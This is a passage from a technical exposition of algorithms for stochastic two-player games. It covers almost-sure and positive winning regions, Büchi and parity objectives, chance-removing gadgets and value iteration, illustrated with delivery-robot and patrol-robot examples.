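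In the pseudocode, PosAttr_C(T, W) is the controller's positive attractor to the part of T inside W, computed in the game restricted to W. PosAttr_E is defined the same way for the environment. In both cases, a random vertex is added if at least one of its successors is already in the attractor.

```
make every vertex of T absorbing
W := V
repeat
    A := PosAttr_C(T, W)
    B := W \ A
    W := W \ PosAttr_E(B, W)
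until B is empty
return W
```

Each removal leaves a proper game. An environment or chance vertex with an edge into the removed set would have been removed too, so the remaining ones keep all their outgoing edges. Each remaining controller vertex keeps at least one outgoing edge.

The table shows the run on the original corridor and on the variant in which the vehicle may stay at e.

| Game | Round | A | B | Removed | W afterwards |
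|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | goal, c1, c2, s0, e | crash | crash, c1 | s0, e, c2, goal |
| Original | 2 | goal, c2, e, s0 | empty | nothing | s0, e, c2, goal |
| With waiting at e | 1 | goal, c1, c2, s0 | crash, e | crash, e, c1, s0, c2 | goal |
| With waiting at e | 2 | goal | empty | nothing | goal |

In the original game, c1 is removed because it has an edge to crash. The vertex s0 stays because the controller can still choose the detour. In the variant, e never enters A because one of its successors is e itself. The environment's attractor to {crash, e} then grows to include c1, then s0, because both of its successors are already in the attractor, and finally c2, because chance may lead from it back to s0.

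### Why the loop is correct

The loop removes only vertices that are not almost-sure winning. In the first round, the environment can keep the play inside B forever and so prevent it from reaching T. The environment can also make the play enter B with positive probability from any vertex in its positive attractor to B.

In later rounds, this reasoning applies as long as the play stays in the current W. Only the controller can leave W, and every exit leads to a vertex that the loop removed earlier. From there, the environment has a strategy that makes the controller fail with positive probability. The environment switches to that strategy when the controller leaves W, so the controller cannot win almost surely by leaving.

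Conversely, the controller wins almost surely from every vertex of the final W. When the loop stops, B is empty, so all of W lies in the controller's positive attractor to T. The controller follows the ranks of this attractor, and no environment move or random move leaves W. From any vertex of W, the play therefore reaches T within the next n moves with probability at least β^n, so the probability that it never reaches T is 0.

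The estimate β^n is crude. For the corridor, where β = 0.1 and n = 6, it is one in a million, but a robot that always detours arrives with probability at least 1/2 in every stretch of three moves.

Every round except the last removes at least one vertex, so there are at most n + 1 rounds. Each round computes two attractors in time O(m), so the total running time is O(n·m).

The number of rounds can grow in proportion to n, as a ladder with k rungs shows. On rung i, the controller can wait at a vertex uᵢ forever or move to a chance vertex rᵢ, which leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise down to uᵢ₋₁, or to a dead end if i = 1. The first round removes the dead end and r₁. After that, the controller can still wait at u₁ but can no longer reach the target from it, so the second round removes u₁ and, with it, r₂. Each further round deals with one more rung, and the loop needs k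 + 2 rounds for 2k + 2 vertices. With 30 rungs, a controller that starts at the top and always moves fails with probability below one in a billion. The loop still correctly rejects every vertex except the target, because none of the others has value exactly 1.

### Repeated visits

For a Büchi objective, the controller must visit T infinitely often, so the target vertices have to keep their outgoing edges. The only change to the pseudocode is to delete its first line. The loop may now also remove target vertices, if the environment can lead the play from them to a vertex where the controller has no chance of reaching T again.

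The argument for removed vertices carries over, because the play makes only finitely many visits before it enters B, and these don't affect the outcome. The controller reaches T with probability 1 from every vertex in the final W. It then moves to a successor in W and reaches T again with probability 1. By countable additivity, the play visits T infinitely often with probability 1. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) proves the same loop correct for repeated visits in systems whose message channels have unboundedly many possible contents. The loop terminates there even though the state space is infinite.

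Suppose the robot goes back from goal to s0 after each delivery and must make infinitely many deliveries. In the original corridor, the loop again returns s0, e, c2 and goal. In the variant with waiting, it returns the empty set because goal now leads only to s0, which the first round removes, so the loop removes goal too.

In games without chance, the loop is the classical algorithm for Büchi objectives. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger, 2011) describes this algorithm and then improves on it. Reachability in these games needs only one attractor, but one is not enough for almost-sure reachability in games with chance, which is the special case of almost-sure Büchi where the target is absorbing.

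The loop also handles the requirement to visit a set B infinitely often or reach a set T once, as when a robot must patrol until somebody switches it off. It is enough to make T absorbing and add it to B. *Rabin Games Revisited* (2026) solves the version of these games without chance in at most n attractor computations. For games with chance, *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) proves that a pair of nested fixed points gives the almost-sure winning region, and extends the construction to parity objectives.

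Finding the vertices from which the controller wins a Büchi objective with positive probability takes an additional outer loop. Each iteration computes the almost-sure region R of the current game and removes the controller's positive attractor to R, until R is empty. The controller wins with positive probability from every removed vertex. The environment can either keep the play in the current game, where the controller wins by its strategy for that game, or move to a vertex removed earlier, from which the controller has a positive chance of winning.

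Once R is empty, the controller's probability of success is 0 at every remaining vertex. By determinacy, the environment has a memoryless strategy under which the controller fails with probability at least some fixed δ > 0, whatever has happened so far. By Lévy's zero-one law, the controller then fails with probability 1.

In the delivery robot example with waiting at e, R is empty from the start, so the robot can't make infinitely many deliveries with positive probability. It can complete a single delivery from s0 with probability 0.9, but it has to go direct each time, so it eventually crashes.

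### Safety

Sure and almost-sure winning coincide for safety objectives, so a single computation gives both winning sets. The algorithm computes the environment's positive attractor to the bad set in time O(m). The environment can force a visit to the bad set with positive probability from any vertex in the attractor, so the controller doesn't win almost surely there. No environment or chance vertex outside the attractor has an edge into it, and each controller vertex outside has an edge that stays outside, so the controller can avoid the bad set on every play. For the bad set {crash}, the attractor is {crash, c1}, and the robot surely wins from s0, e, c2 and goal.

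Positive winning for safety is harder to compute. By determinacy, the controller can avoid the bad set with positive probability from exactly those vertices where the environment can't force a visit to it with probability 1. The algorithm runs the loop for almost-sure reachability with the players exchanged and the bad set as the target, then takes the complement.

In the corridor, the exchanged loop returns only the vertex crash, so the robot has a positive chance of staying safe when it starts from any other vertex, including c1. For the robot whose brakes can fail at every step, the exchanged loop would return every vertex after one round.

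### Extracting the strategy

The proofs also construct pure memoryless strategies. For safety, the controller may take any edge that stays in the winning region.

For almost-sure reachability, the robot has to lower the rank at each of its moves, using the ranks from the last round of the loop. Staying in the region isn't enough, because if the robot could also wait at s0, it could remain in {s0, e, c2, goal} forever without reaching the goal. In the corridor, the first round adds s0 to the attractor because of its edge to c1, so a strategy based on those ranks would take the direct route and risk a crash. By the last round, c1 has been removed, the ranks of goal, c2, e and s0 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the robot takes the detour. The same strategy works for a Büchi objective, except that at a target vertex the controller may move to any successor in W.

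The same run also gives the environment a memoryless strategy. In B, the environment moves to a successor in B, and in the attractor to B, it moves to a successor of lower rank. In the variant with waiting, B contains e after the first round, and the environment can stay in B by taking the edge from e to itself. The resulting strategy is "always wait at e", from which a designer can see which edge defeats the specification.

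A single strategy is often more restrictive than necessary. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, compute templates that describe infinitely many winning strategies at once. A template has three parts:

- edges that the controller must never take;
- groups of edges, where a controller that keeps returning to the start of an edge in a group must keep taking edges from that group;
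- edges that it may take only finitely often.

For the robot that can also wait at s0, a suitable template forbids the edge from s0 to c1 and puts the edge from s0 to e in a group of its own. The robot may then wait for any finite time. If a requirement is added later, such as letting a battery cool before each trip, the controller can often adapt within the template without solving the game again. In earlier experiments by Anand and colleagues on games without chance, adapting a template to additional objectives was faster than starting over.

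### Faster algorithms

The classical loop searches the whole graph in every round, even when the round removes only two vertices, as on the ladder. Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger reduced the time for solving Büchi games without random moves to O(n²) by searching sparser graphs first.

For i = 1, 2, … up to log n, the algorithm keeps a graph Gᵢ. It contains all outgoing edges of vertices that have at most 2^i of them, and the first 2^i incoming edges of every vertex, so it has at most 2^(i+1)·n edges. The algorithm looks for a set without target vertices that the controller can't leave and in which the environment can stay. A controller vertex with outgoing edges missing from Gᵢ might have a way out, so the algorithm treats it like a target. Any set it finds is therefore also a trap in the full graph.

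If the search first succeeds in Gᵢ, the set it finds has at least 2^(i−1) vertices, since the search would have found a smaller one in Gᵢ₋₁. The searches up to and including Gᵢ take O(2^i·n) time, or O(n) for each vertex that the algorithm then deletes. The algorithm deletes each vertex at most once, so the total time is O(n²).

An earlier reduction turns almost-sure Büchi games with chance into Büchi games without chance that are larger by only a constant factor. The O(n²) bound therefore also holds for almost-sure Büchi and reachability games with chance. The gain over O(n·m) grows with the density of the graph. For 10,000 vertices and 10 million edges, n·m is 10^11 and n² is 10^8. With three outgoing edges per vertex, n·m is only three times n², a difference that constant factors can easily outweigh. For such sparse graphs without chance, an older algorithm already ran in O(n²/log n) time.

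The same paper also gives algorithms that update the winning set of a Büchi game without chance when an engineer adds controller edges one after another, or removes them one after another. Each update takes O(n) time on average, while solving the game from scratch would take O(n²).

In a Markov decision process, where only the controller has choices, an algorithm can also solve almost-sure Büchi by first computing the maximal end components, the largest sets in which the controller can stay forever while moving between any two vertices. It then solves almost-sure reachability with the components that contain a target vertex as the goal. Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger compute the components in O(n²) as well.

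Such improvements also speed up more complex analyses. According to *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), solving a parity objective with d priorities in a Markov decision process takes O(d) calls to a Büchi algorithm. All methods used in practice for such objectives perform this qualitative analysis before computing numerical values.

### Computing with sets instead of single vertices

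A system with 100 on-off variables has 2^100 states, too many to list. Symbolic algorithms store a set of states as a formula or a decision diagram (a compressed graph of yes-no tests) and process the whole set in one operation. Researchers measure their efficiency by the number of these operations.

Three operations are enough for the loop:

- Pre_C(Y) is the set of controller vertices with at least one successor in Y.
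- Pre_E(Y) is the set of environment vertices with all successors in Y.
- Pre_R(Z, Y) is the set of chance vertices with all successors in Z and at least one in Y.

In this notation, the almost-sure winning region for reaching T is

νZ. μY. (T ∪ Pre_C(Y) ∪ Pre_E(Y) ∪ Pre_R(Z, Y)).

The μ stands for a least fixed point, so Y starts empty and grows until it no longer changes. The ν stands for a greatest fixed point, so Z starts as the set of all vertices, and each completed Y becomes the next Z until Z stops shrinking. The inner computation collects the vertices that can reach T with positive probability while chance can't lead the play out of Z. In the corridor, the first round removes crash from Z and the second removes c1. Z then stays at s0, e, c2 and goal.

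For a Büchi objective, the formula replaces T by the target vertices from which the controller can ensure that the next vertex is in Z. These are the vertices of T that belong to the controller and have some successor in Z, and those that belong to the environment or chance and have all their successors in Z. Phalakarn and colleagues state both formulas, but their Büchi formula has an intersection sign where a union is needed. As printed, it excludes every target vertex that belongs to the environment.

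Each fixed point needs at most about n rounds, so the nested computation takes O(n²) set operations. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives the same bound for Büchi games without chance. It also gives an algorithm for weak automata, in which each strongly connected component is either entirely accepting or entirely rejecting. That algorithm computes the least and greatest fixed points separately instead of nesting them, but its worst case is still quadratic. *INTERLEAVE* (2025) gives a faster symbolic algorithm for end components.

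The bound of n² operations does not guarantee a fast computation when n is 2^100. Symbolic methods work well if the fixed-point computations converge after a few rounds and the intermediate sets have short descriptions, but neither is certain in advance. If a robot has to cross a corridor of 1,000 cells one cell at a time, the computation needs at least 1,000 inner rounds, however compactly each set is stored.

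## Parity conditions: removing chance from the game

A parity objective can require the controller to visit one set infinitely often and another, higher-ranked one only finitely often. The attractor loop that solves Büchi objectives doesn't find the almost-sure winning region for such objectives. An algorithm can either replace every chance vertex with a few controller and environment vertices and then solve a game without chance, or keep the chance vertices and compute attractors inside a recursion.

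### Why one attractor loop is not enough

Suppose a security robot patrols a hall where someone can set off an alarm at any time. After an alarm, the robot either restarts its patrol at once or first attempts a repair, which prevents all further alarms with probability 1/2. The robot must patrol forever and ensure that the alarm sounds only finitely often.

| Vertex | Owner | Priority | Outgoing edges |
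|---|---|---|---|
| hall | environment | 2 | quiet, to hall; trigger, to alarm |
| alarm | controller | 3 | restart, to hall; repair, to c |
| c | chance | 1 | to fixed with probability 1/2; to hall with probability 1/2 |
| fixed | absorbing | 2 | to itself only |

A robot that always chooses the repair wins almost surely from every vertex. Infinitely many alarms would require every repair to fail, which has probability 0. If the alarms stop, the play stays in hall or fixed forever, and the highest recurring priority is 2.

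The Büchi loop with target {hall, fixed} also returns all four vertices, but only because it ignores priority 3, and the strategy it extracts is wrong. The robot always restarts, because the edge from alarm to hall leads straight to the target, so a person who keeps triggering the alarm makes priority 3 recur. Without the repair edge, the loop would still return every vertex, although the environment would then surely win from hall and alarm.

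Treating the alarm as a bad set to avoid is too strict. The robot can be certain that the alarm never sounds only from *fixed*. Adding the vertices from which it reaches *fixed* with probability 1 doesn't help, because the person can stay quiet in the hall forever. The robot still wins from *hall*, because it wins by patrolling if the alarms stop, and some repair eventually works if they continue. The environment decides which of these happens, so an algorithm has to consider both together.

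### Replacing a chance vertex by a gadget

*Simple stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2003) translates stochastic parity games into parity games without chance. The translation replaces each chance vertex with a gadget, a small group of controller and environment vertices, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The controller wins the new game from an original vertex exactly when it wins the stochastic game almost surely from that vertex.

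The details below follow *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014), which extends the gadget to controllers with incomplete information. For these controllers, a third, fully informed player makes the helpful choices inside the gadget. A controller that sees everything can make these choices itself. In the paper, the lowest priority decides the winner, so the priority numbers here are converted.

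Let D be the smallest even number that is at least as large as every priority in the game. Take a chance vertex v with priority q. The gadget for v has three moves:

1. The vertex v now belongs to the environment and keeps priority q. The environment names an even number e between q − 1 and D.
2. The play moves to a controller vertex, which also has priority q. If e is below D, the controller answers with e or e + 1. If e is D, the only possible answer is D.
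3. The play moves to a vertex whose priority is the answer. If the answer is even, this vertex belongs to the environment, which picks one of v's original successors. If the answer is odd, it belongs to the controller, and the controller picks.

If q is odd and the environment names q − 1, the controller should always answer q, so the answer q − 1 is superfluous. Answering q lets the controller pick the successor and adds no new priority, because the vertex v has already contributed q. The version that Phalakarn and colleagues use to compute strategy templates leaves out the answer q − 1.

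For the vertex c of the patrol game, q is 1 and D is 4:

| Environment names | Controller answers | Who picks between fixed and hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | controller |
| 2 | 2 | environment |
| 2 | 3 | controller |
| 4 | 4 | environment |

This gadget has eight vertices: c itself, three for the numbers and four for the answers. The patrol game therefore grows from 4 vertices to 11. In general, a game with n vertices, m edges and d priorities becomes one with O(n·d) vertices and O(m·d) edges.

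In the gadget, a player who picks the successor has to accept a priority that helps the opponent. This priority is even when the environment picks and odd when the controller does.

When the environment names a number e below D, it in effect claims that e + 1 will be the highest recurring priority. The controller can either concede one occurrence of e + 1 and pick the successor itself, or take an occurrence of e and let the environment pick. In the second case, the environment has to make its claim come true by steering the play towards a vertex with priority e + 1.

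In the gadget, the environment can choose any outcome by naming D, which represents bad luck. It loses if it does so infinitely often, because no odd priority is higher than D. This matches the requirement that an almost-sure strategy withstand any finite run of unfavourable draws, but not an endless one.

In the patrol game, the robot again chooses the repair after every alarm. If the environment names 0 or 2, the controller answers 1 or 3 and picks fixed, after which the answer's priority never occurs again. If the environment names 4, the environment can send the play back to hall, but each round through hall, alarm and c then includes priority 4. The controller therefore wins the new game from every vertex. The controller must not answer 2, because the environment could then return to hall every time, making the alarm's 3 the highest recurring priority.

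### Why both games have the same winning vertices

From every vertex of a parity game without chance, one player has a memoryless strategy that wins surely. Let W be the set of original vertices from which the controller wins the gadget game, and let σ′ be a memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex in W. Let σ be the strategy in the stochastic game that makes the same choices as σ′ at the controller's vertices.

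A play that follows σ never leaves W. Moves by the two players clearly stay in W, and a chance vertex in W has no successor outside W, because otherwise the environment could name D in the gadget, pick that successor and win from there. With probability 1, the vertices that the play visits infinitely often form an end component, so we only need to show that every end component in W under σ has an even highest priority.

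Suppose that one of these end components, C, had an odd highest priority p. In the gadget game, the environment could then name p − 1 at every chance vertex of C. If the controller answers p, priority p occurs, and the play stays in C whichever successor the controller picks, because an end component contains all successors of its chance vertices. If the controller answers p − 1, the environment moves one step closer to a vertex with priority p, as it also does at its own vertices. In both cases p recurs and no higher priority does. The environment would then beat σ′ from a vertex of W, which is impossible. So σ wins the stochastic game almost surely from W.

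For the converse, let τ′ be a memoryless strategy with which the environment wins the gadget game from every vertex outside W. Let τ make the same choices at the environment's vertices in the stochastic game. Against τ, the controller faces a Markov decision process, so we need to check only its memoryless strategies. Fixing one of these strategies gives a Markov chain.

Suppose this chain had a bottom component outside W whose highest priority p is even. The controller could then defeat τ′ in the gadget game. When the environment names a number e of at least p, the controller answers e. When e is smaller, the controller answers e + 1, which is still below p, and moves one step closer to a vertex with priority p. The highest recurring priority would then be even, so no such component exists.

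The chain also can't reach W with probability 1 from a vertex outside W. If it did, the controller could answer every number below D with the next odd number and move one step closer to W. The environment would then lose, because it would have to either name D infinitely often or let the play enter W. So from every vertex outside W, the play has a positive probability of reaching a bottom component in which the environment wins.

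The proof also shows how to convert a strategy back to the original game, by keeping the choices at the original controller vertices and discarding those inside the gadgets. In the patrol game, this keeps "choose the repair" and drops "pick fixed", because the robot cannot decide whether a repair succeeds. The resulting strategy is pure and memoryless. The environment's strategy converts back in the same way and makes the controller fail with positive probability from every vertex outside W.

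After the translation, any algorithm for ordinary parity games applies, including the quasi-polynomial ones. According to *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, the solver GIST computes almost-sure winning regions this way. The disadvantage is that the translation enlarges the graph, especially if most vertices are chance vertices.

### A recursion that keeps the chance vertices

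*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) describes two ways to compute the almost-sure winning region: the gadget, and a recursive algorithm that Hahn, Schewe, Turrini and Zhang published in 2016. The recursive algorithm adapts McNaughton and Zielonka's classical algorithm for parity games without chance. It removes part of the game, solves the rest and uses the result to decide whether other vertices belong to the winning region.

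In the pseudocode, PosAttr_C and PosAttr_E are the players' positive attractors. The loop from the previous section computes AsAttr_C(W′), the set of vertices from which the controller can reach W′ with probability 1. The algorithm returns the controller's almost-sure winning region W and its complement L, from which the environment can win with positive probability.

```
Solve(G)
    if G is empty: return (empty, empty)
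    p := highest priority in G
    T := all vertices with priority p
    if p is even
        (W', L') := Solve(G \ PosAttr_C(T))
        if L' is empty: return (G, empty)
        B := PosAttr_E(L')
        (W'', L'') := Solve(G \ B)
        return (W'', L'' ∪ B)
    if p is odd
        (W', L') := Solve(G \ PosAttr_E(T))
        if W' is empty: return (empty, G)
        B := AsAttr_C(W')
        H := G \ B, in which each chance vertex that had an edge
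             into B gets an even priority no lower than any other
        (W'', L'') := Solve(H)
        return (W'' ∪ B, L'')
```

Suppose p is even. If the controller wins almost surely from every vertex outside its attractor to T, it wins everywhere. A play that keeps returning to the attractor visits T infinitely often with probability 1, and a play that eventually stays outside follows a winning strategy there. Otherwise, L′ is nonempty. Neither the controller nor chance can leave the subgame that the recursive call solved, so the environment's strategy from L′ also works in the full game. The environment therefore wins with positive probability from all of B. No environment or chance edge leads into B from the rest of the game, so the algorithm can delete B and continue.

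If p is odd, the players' roles are reversed, but the deletion must also account for any chance vertices outside B that have edges into B. The controller wins almost surely from B, so deleting those edges would remove an opportunity to win. A play that visits such a vertex infinitely often enters B with probability 1, so the algorithm gives the vertex the highest even priority until the recursive call returns.

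In the patrol game, the highest priority is 3, and the environment's positive attractor to alarm contains alarm, hall and c. Only the vertex fixed remains, and the controller wins there. No other vertex reaches fixed with probability 1, so B is {fixed}. The next call receives hall, alarm and c, and c now has priority 4. The controller's attractor to c contains alarm, through the repair edge, which leaves hall with only its quiet edge. The controller wins from hall too, so the algorithm correctly returns all four vertices and the strategy of repairing after every alarm.

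If c kept priority 1, the game in the second call would contain only a loop through an alarm, and the call would return hall, alarm and c as winning for the environment. Phalakarn and Hasuo's pseudocode contains this mistake. In their model, a player picks an action and chance then determines the next vertex, and their algorithm deletes every action that might lead into the removed set. In the patrol game, it would delete the repair action and return only fixed. Their paper presents the first value iteration for stochastic parity games. This value iteration calls the qualitative algorithm in every round, so an implementation should include the change of priority.

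For a game with n vertices, m edges and d priorities, the 2016 implementation needs at most about m·(n/d + 1)^d steps, which is exponential in d. A variant that first searches for winning sets of up to √n vertices takes n^O(√n) steps.

Hahn and colleagues tested the algorithm on two robots that took turns on a square grid. A robot could move one field, or try to move two and succeed half the time. One robot had to visit marked zones in a given order with probability 1, whatever the other did. For one such requirement on a 24-by-24 grid, the algorithm took 11 seconds. The gadget method took 79 seconds to build the larger game and another 40 to solve it with the classical recursion. A different solver, with a better worst-case bound for small numbers of priorities, had not finished the larger game after 30 minutes.

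The longest run of the direct algorithm took 38 seconds, on a game with more than 90 million vertices. Building the product of the grid and the parity automaton took far longer than solving it. These games had at most five priorities, and the algorithm never made more than five recursive calls, so performance could be much worse on games with dozens of priorities.

In 2026, Doyen and Guha used a similar recursion for games with two parity conditions, one of which must hold surely and the other almost surely. If the highest priority of the sure condition is even, their algorithm first deletes every vertex from which the controller can't satisfy both conditions almost surely.

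### Chance as a fair opponent

If a play visits a chance vertex infinitely often, then with probability 1 it takes each of the vertex's outgoing edges infinitely often. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that relies only on this property. In its games, certain environment edges are live. A play is fair if, whenever it visits the start of a live edge infinitely often, it also takes that edge infinitely often. The controller wins if it satisfies the objective on every fair play.

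To remove chance from a game, one gives all chance vertices to the environment and marks their edges as live, which does not enlarge the graph. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the controller then wins from exactly the vertices where it could win almost surely in the original game, and with the same strategies.

Half of this result follows immediately, because random plays are fair with probability 1, so a strategy that wins every fair play wins almost surely. The other half is less obvious, because fairness restricts the environment less than chance does. For example, at a vertex with live edges to a and b, the environment may alternate between them forever, which has probability 0 if the edges are chosen by fair coin flips.

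The difference doesn't matter for a parity objective, which depends only on the recurring vertices, those visited infinitely often. When the controller follows a memoryless strategy, the recurring vertices of a fair play include all successors of every recurring chance vertex, so they form an end component. In the stochastic game, the environment can reach the same end component with positive probability, keep the play there, and visit all its vertices infinitely often.

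The live edges have to belong to the product of the system and the automaton, not to the original graph. Suppose the requirement is that a occurs twice in a row infinitely often. Random draws satisfy it with probability 1, but an environment that alternates between a and b violates it and is still fair on the original graph. In the product, the automaton's state records the last draw, so the vertex has a separate copy for when the last draw was a. The alternating environment always picks b at this copy, so it is not fair in the product.

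A fairness assumption can also replace invented probabilities in a model. If the modeller marks the edge from e to goal as live in the corridor with waiting, the vehicle may wait for any finite time, in any pattern, but must eventually let the robot pass. The detour then succeeds on every fair play, and the modeller does not have to estimate how likely the vehicle is to move.

The resulting algorithm is a nested fixed point over sets of vertices, similar to the one for Büchi objectives. It uses two operations. Cpre(Y) contains the vertices from which the controller can make sure that the next vertex is in Y, if chance counts as an opponent. Apre(Z, Y) adds the set Pre_R(Z, Y) from the previous section, the chance vertices that may lead to Y and can't lead out of Z. With Cᵢ for the set of vertices with priority i, the almost-sure winning region for priorities 1 to 4 is

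νY₄. μX₃. νY₂. μX₁. (C₄ ∩ Cpre(Y₄)) ∪ ((C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃) ∩ Apre(Y₄, X₃)) ∪ (C₂ ∩ Cpre(Y₂)) ∪ (C₁ ∩ Apre(Y₂, X₁)).

The formula for games without chance has C₃ ∩ Cpre(X₃) as its second term and C₁ ∩ Cpre(X₁) as its last. Replacing Cpre by Apre in these two terms is not enough. In the patrol game, the resulting formula would return only the vertex fixed. The vertex c has priority 1, but its edge to fixed is why the alarms stop, so the computation must consider c at the stage for priority 3. The union C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ensures this, and the change of priority in the recursive algorithm serves the same purpose.

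For 2k priorities, the computation takes O(n^(k+1)) set operations, regardless of the number of live edges. Banerjee and colleagues also treat Rabin objectives, which consist of k pairs of sets. The controller wins if, for at least one pair, the play visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. Their algorithm takes O(n^(k+2)·k!) set operations, while an earlier method based on gadgets takes O((n(k+1))^(k+2)·(k+1)!).

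Their tool Fairsyn implements the Rabin algorithm with decision diagrams. A simpler version, which encoded each live edge as an extra Rabin pair, did not finish within two hours on any randomly generated game with more than four live edges.

The full version solved much larger games. In one case study, three threads of a network program share two queues, and a resource manager must prevent deadlocks, assuming the scheduler never neglects a thread forever. Fairsyn found the right policy, which is never to add a new packet to the broadcast queue while the output queue is full. The smallest instance had 5.3 million vertices and took 7 seconds. The largest had 87 million vertices and 90 million live edges and took 203 seconds, on a machine with 48 processor cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. These figures don't show whether Fairsyn or the direct recursion is faster, because the two experiments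 used different games and machines.

### Winning with positive probability

As with safety objectives, an algorithm can find the positively winning vertices by solving the environment's almost-sure problem. It swaps the controller's and the environment's vertices, raises every priority by one, computes the almost-sure winning region and takes its complement. Both changes are necessary. Phalakarn and Hasuo's pseudocode raises the priorities but doesn't swap the vertices, so it computes where the controller could make itself lose.

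Suppose a failed repair destroys the security robot, so that c leads either to fixed or to an absorbing vertex, broken, that has priority 3. The environment wins almost surely only from broken, so the controller wins with positive probability from the other four vertices. The controller no longer wins almost surely from hall, alarm and c, because the person can trigger the alarm, and the robot's best option is then a repair that fails half the time.

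Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a gadget for positive winning. It removes the environment's option of naming D and gives the controller an extra choice at the start. The controller can now pick the chance vertex's successor itself, but the play then visits priority D + 1, which is odd and higher than all others, so the controller loses if it does this infinitely often. In the modified patrol game, one use is enough. The controller takes this option at c, visits priority 5 and picks fixed, and the play never visits that priority again.

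## Computing the exact probability of winning

Where neither player wins almost surely, qualitative analysis can't show whether the controller's probability of winning meets a threshold such as 0.99, so the value itself must be computed. For reachability objectives (simple stochastic games), three families of algorithms do this: value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming. All three start from the same equations.

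### The optimality equations

The equations have one unknown x(v) for each vertex v:

- x(v) = 1 if v is in the target;
- x(v) is the maximum of x over the successors of v if v belongs to the controller;
- x(v) is the minimum of x over the successors of v if v belongs to the environment;
- x(v) is the average of x over the successors of v, weighted by their probabilities, if v belongs to chance.

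For the original corridor, they are

x(s0) = max(x(c1), x(e)), x(e) = min(x(goal), x(c2)),
x(c1) = 0.9·x(goal) + 0.1·x(crash), x(c2) = ½·x(goal) + ½·x(s0),
x(goal) = 1, x(crash) = x(crash).

The value satisfies these equations because after one move the game continues from the next vertex. The equations may have other solutions, since any number satisfies the equation for crash, even though the robot's chance of arriving from there is 0. The value is the least solution, the one that is lowest at every vertex.

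The proof also gives an algorithm, value iteration. Let x₀ be 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and compute each xₖ₊₁ by substituting xₖ into the right-hand sides of the equations. Then xₖ(v) is the highest probability of reaching the target within k moves that the controller can guarantee from v. These probabilities never decrease as k grows, so they approach a limit L, which solves the equations. Any other solution y between 0 and 1 is at least x₀ everywhere. Substituting into the right-hand sides preserves this order, so y is at least xₖ for every k, and hence at least L.

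We still have to show that L is the value. The controller can guarantee a winning probability of at least xₖ for every k, so it can get as close to L as it likes. It can't do better than L if the environment always moves to a successor with the lowest L. Whatever the controller does, the expected value of L at the current vertex then never rises. Since L is 1 on the target, the probability of reaching the target within k moves is at most L at the start vertex, for every k.

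On the corridor, the first updates give these numbers:

| Update | c1 | c2 | e | s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The estimate at s0 rises at every third update, from 0.9 to 0.95, 0.975 and so on. Each rise halves the distance to the value 1, but no update reaches it. Running the qualitative analysis first would show that the value at s0 is 1, so a tool would need the iteration only for vertices with values strictly between 0 and 1.

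### When to stop

Suppose a robot keeps trying a door. Each attempt opens the door with probability 0.001, breaks the lock for good with probability 0.001, and otherwise changes nothing. Opening the door and breaking the lock are equally likely, so the value is ½. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one update and 0.001998 after two. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after the second update and report 0.002. With a threshold of one in a million, it would run for about 3,450 updates and still be off by 0.0005, which is 500 times the threshold.

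Model checkers nevertheless used this stopping rule for years. Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018), in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, gave the first practical rule that guarantees a chosen precision. Until then, the only guarantee came from rounding the estimate to the exact value. This works once the estimate is close enough, because the value is a fraction whose denominator has a known bound. But this method takes a number of updates exponential in the size of the game, even when the estimate is good much earlier.

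A second sequence that approaches the value from above gives a more useful guarantee. The algorithm starts this sequence at 1 everywhere except at vertices already known to have value 0, and updates it with the same equations. The value always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. In the original corridor, the upper sequence stays at the correct value of 1 at s0, and the lower one comes within a millionth of it after 53 updates.

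However, the upper sequence approaches the greatest solution of the equations, which may be larger than the value. Take the corridor in which the vehicle can stay at e, and let the robot also wait at s0. The qualitative analysis settles e and crash at 0. The equation for s0 is then

x(s0) = max(0.9, 0, x(s0)).

Every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies the equation. The upper sequence starts at 1 and stays there, although the value is 0.9. Waiting appears to be worth 1 only because the estimate for s0 is computed from its own previous value.

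### End components and their best exits

Such circular estimates arise in end components, where the play can stay forever. In a game, staying there may require both players to cooperate. In the corridor with both kinds of waiting, {s0} and {e} are end components, in addition to goal and crash. The set {s0, e, c2} is not one, because chance can lead from c2 to goal.

In a Markov decision process where only the controller has choices, merging each end component into a single vertex solves the problem. The controller can reach every exit of the component with probability 1, so all vertices in the component have the same value. The merged vertex keeps only the edges that leave the component. Both sequences then converge to the value.

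In a game, vertices of the same end component can have different values. Suppose the environment controls a dispatcher at vertex p, who sends the robot to q or r. From either vertex, the robot can return to p or leave on a route that succeeds with probability 0.4 from q and 0.5 from r. The dispatcher always chooses q, so p and q have value 0.4, while r has value 0.5. Merging all three would wrongly give them the same value.

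Merging only p and q would be correct, but an algorithm has to know first that the exit at q is worse. If both exits had the same value and the algorithm knew them only through converging estimates, it might never find out that they were equal. Kelmendi and colleagues therefore leave the graph unchanged and lower the upper estimates instead. After each update, their algorithm does the following:

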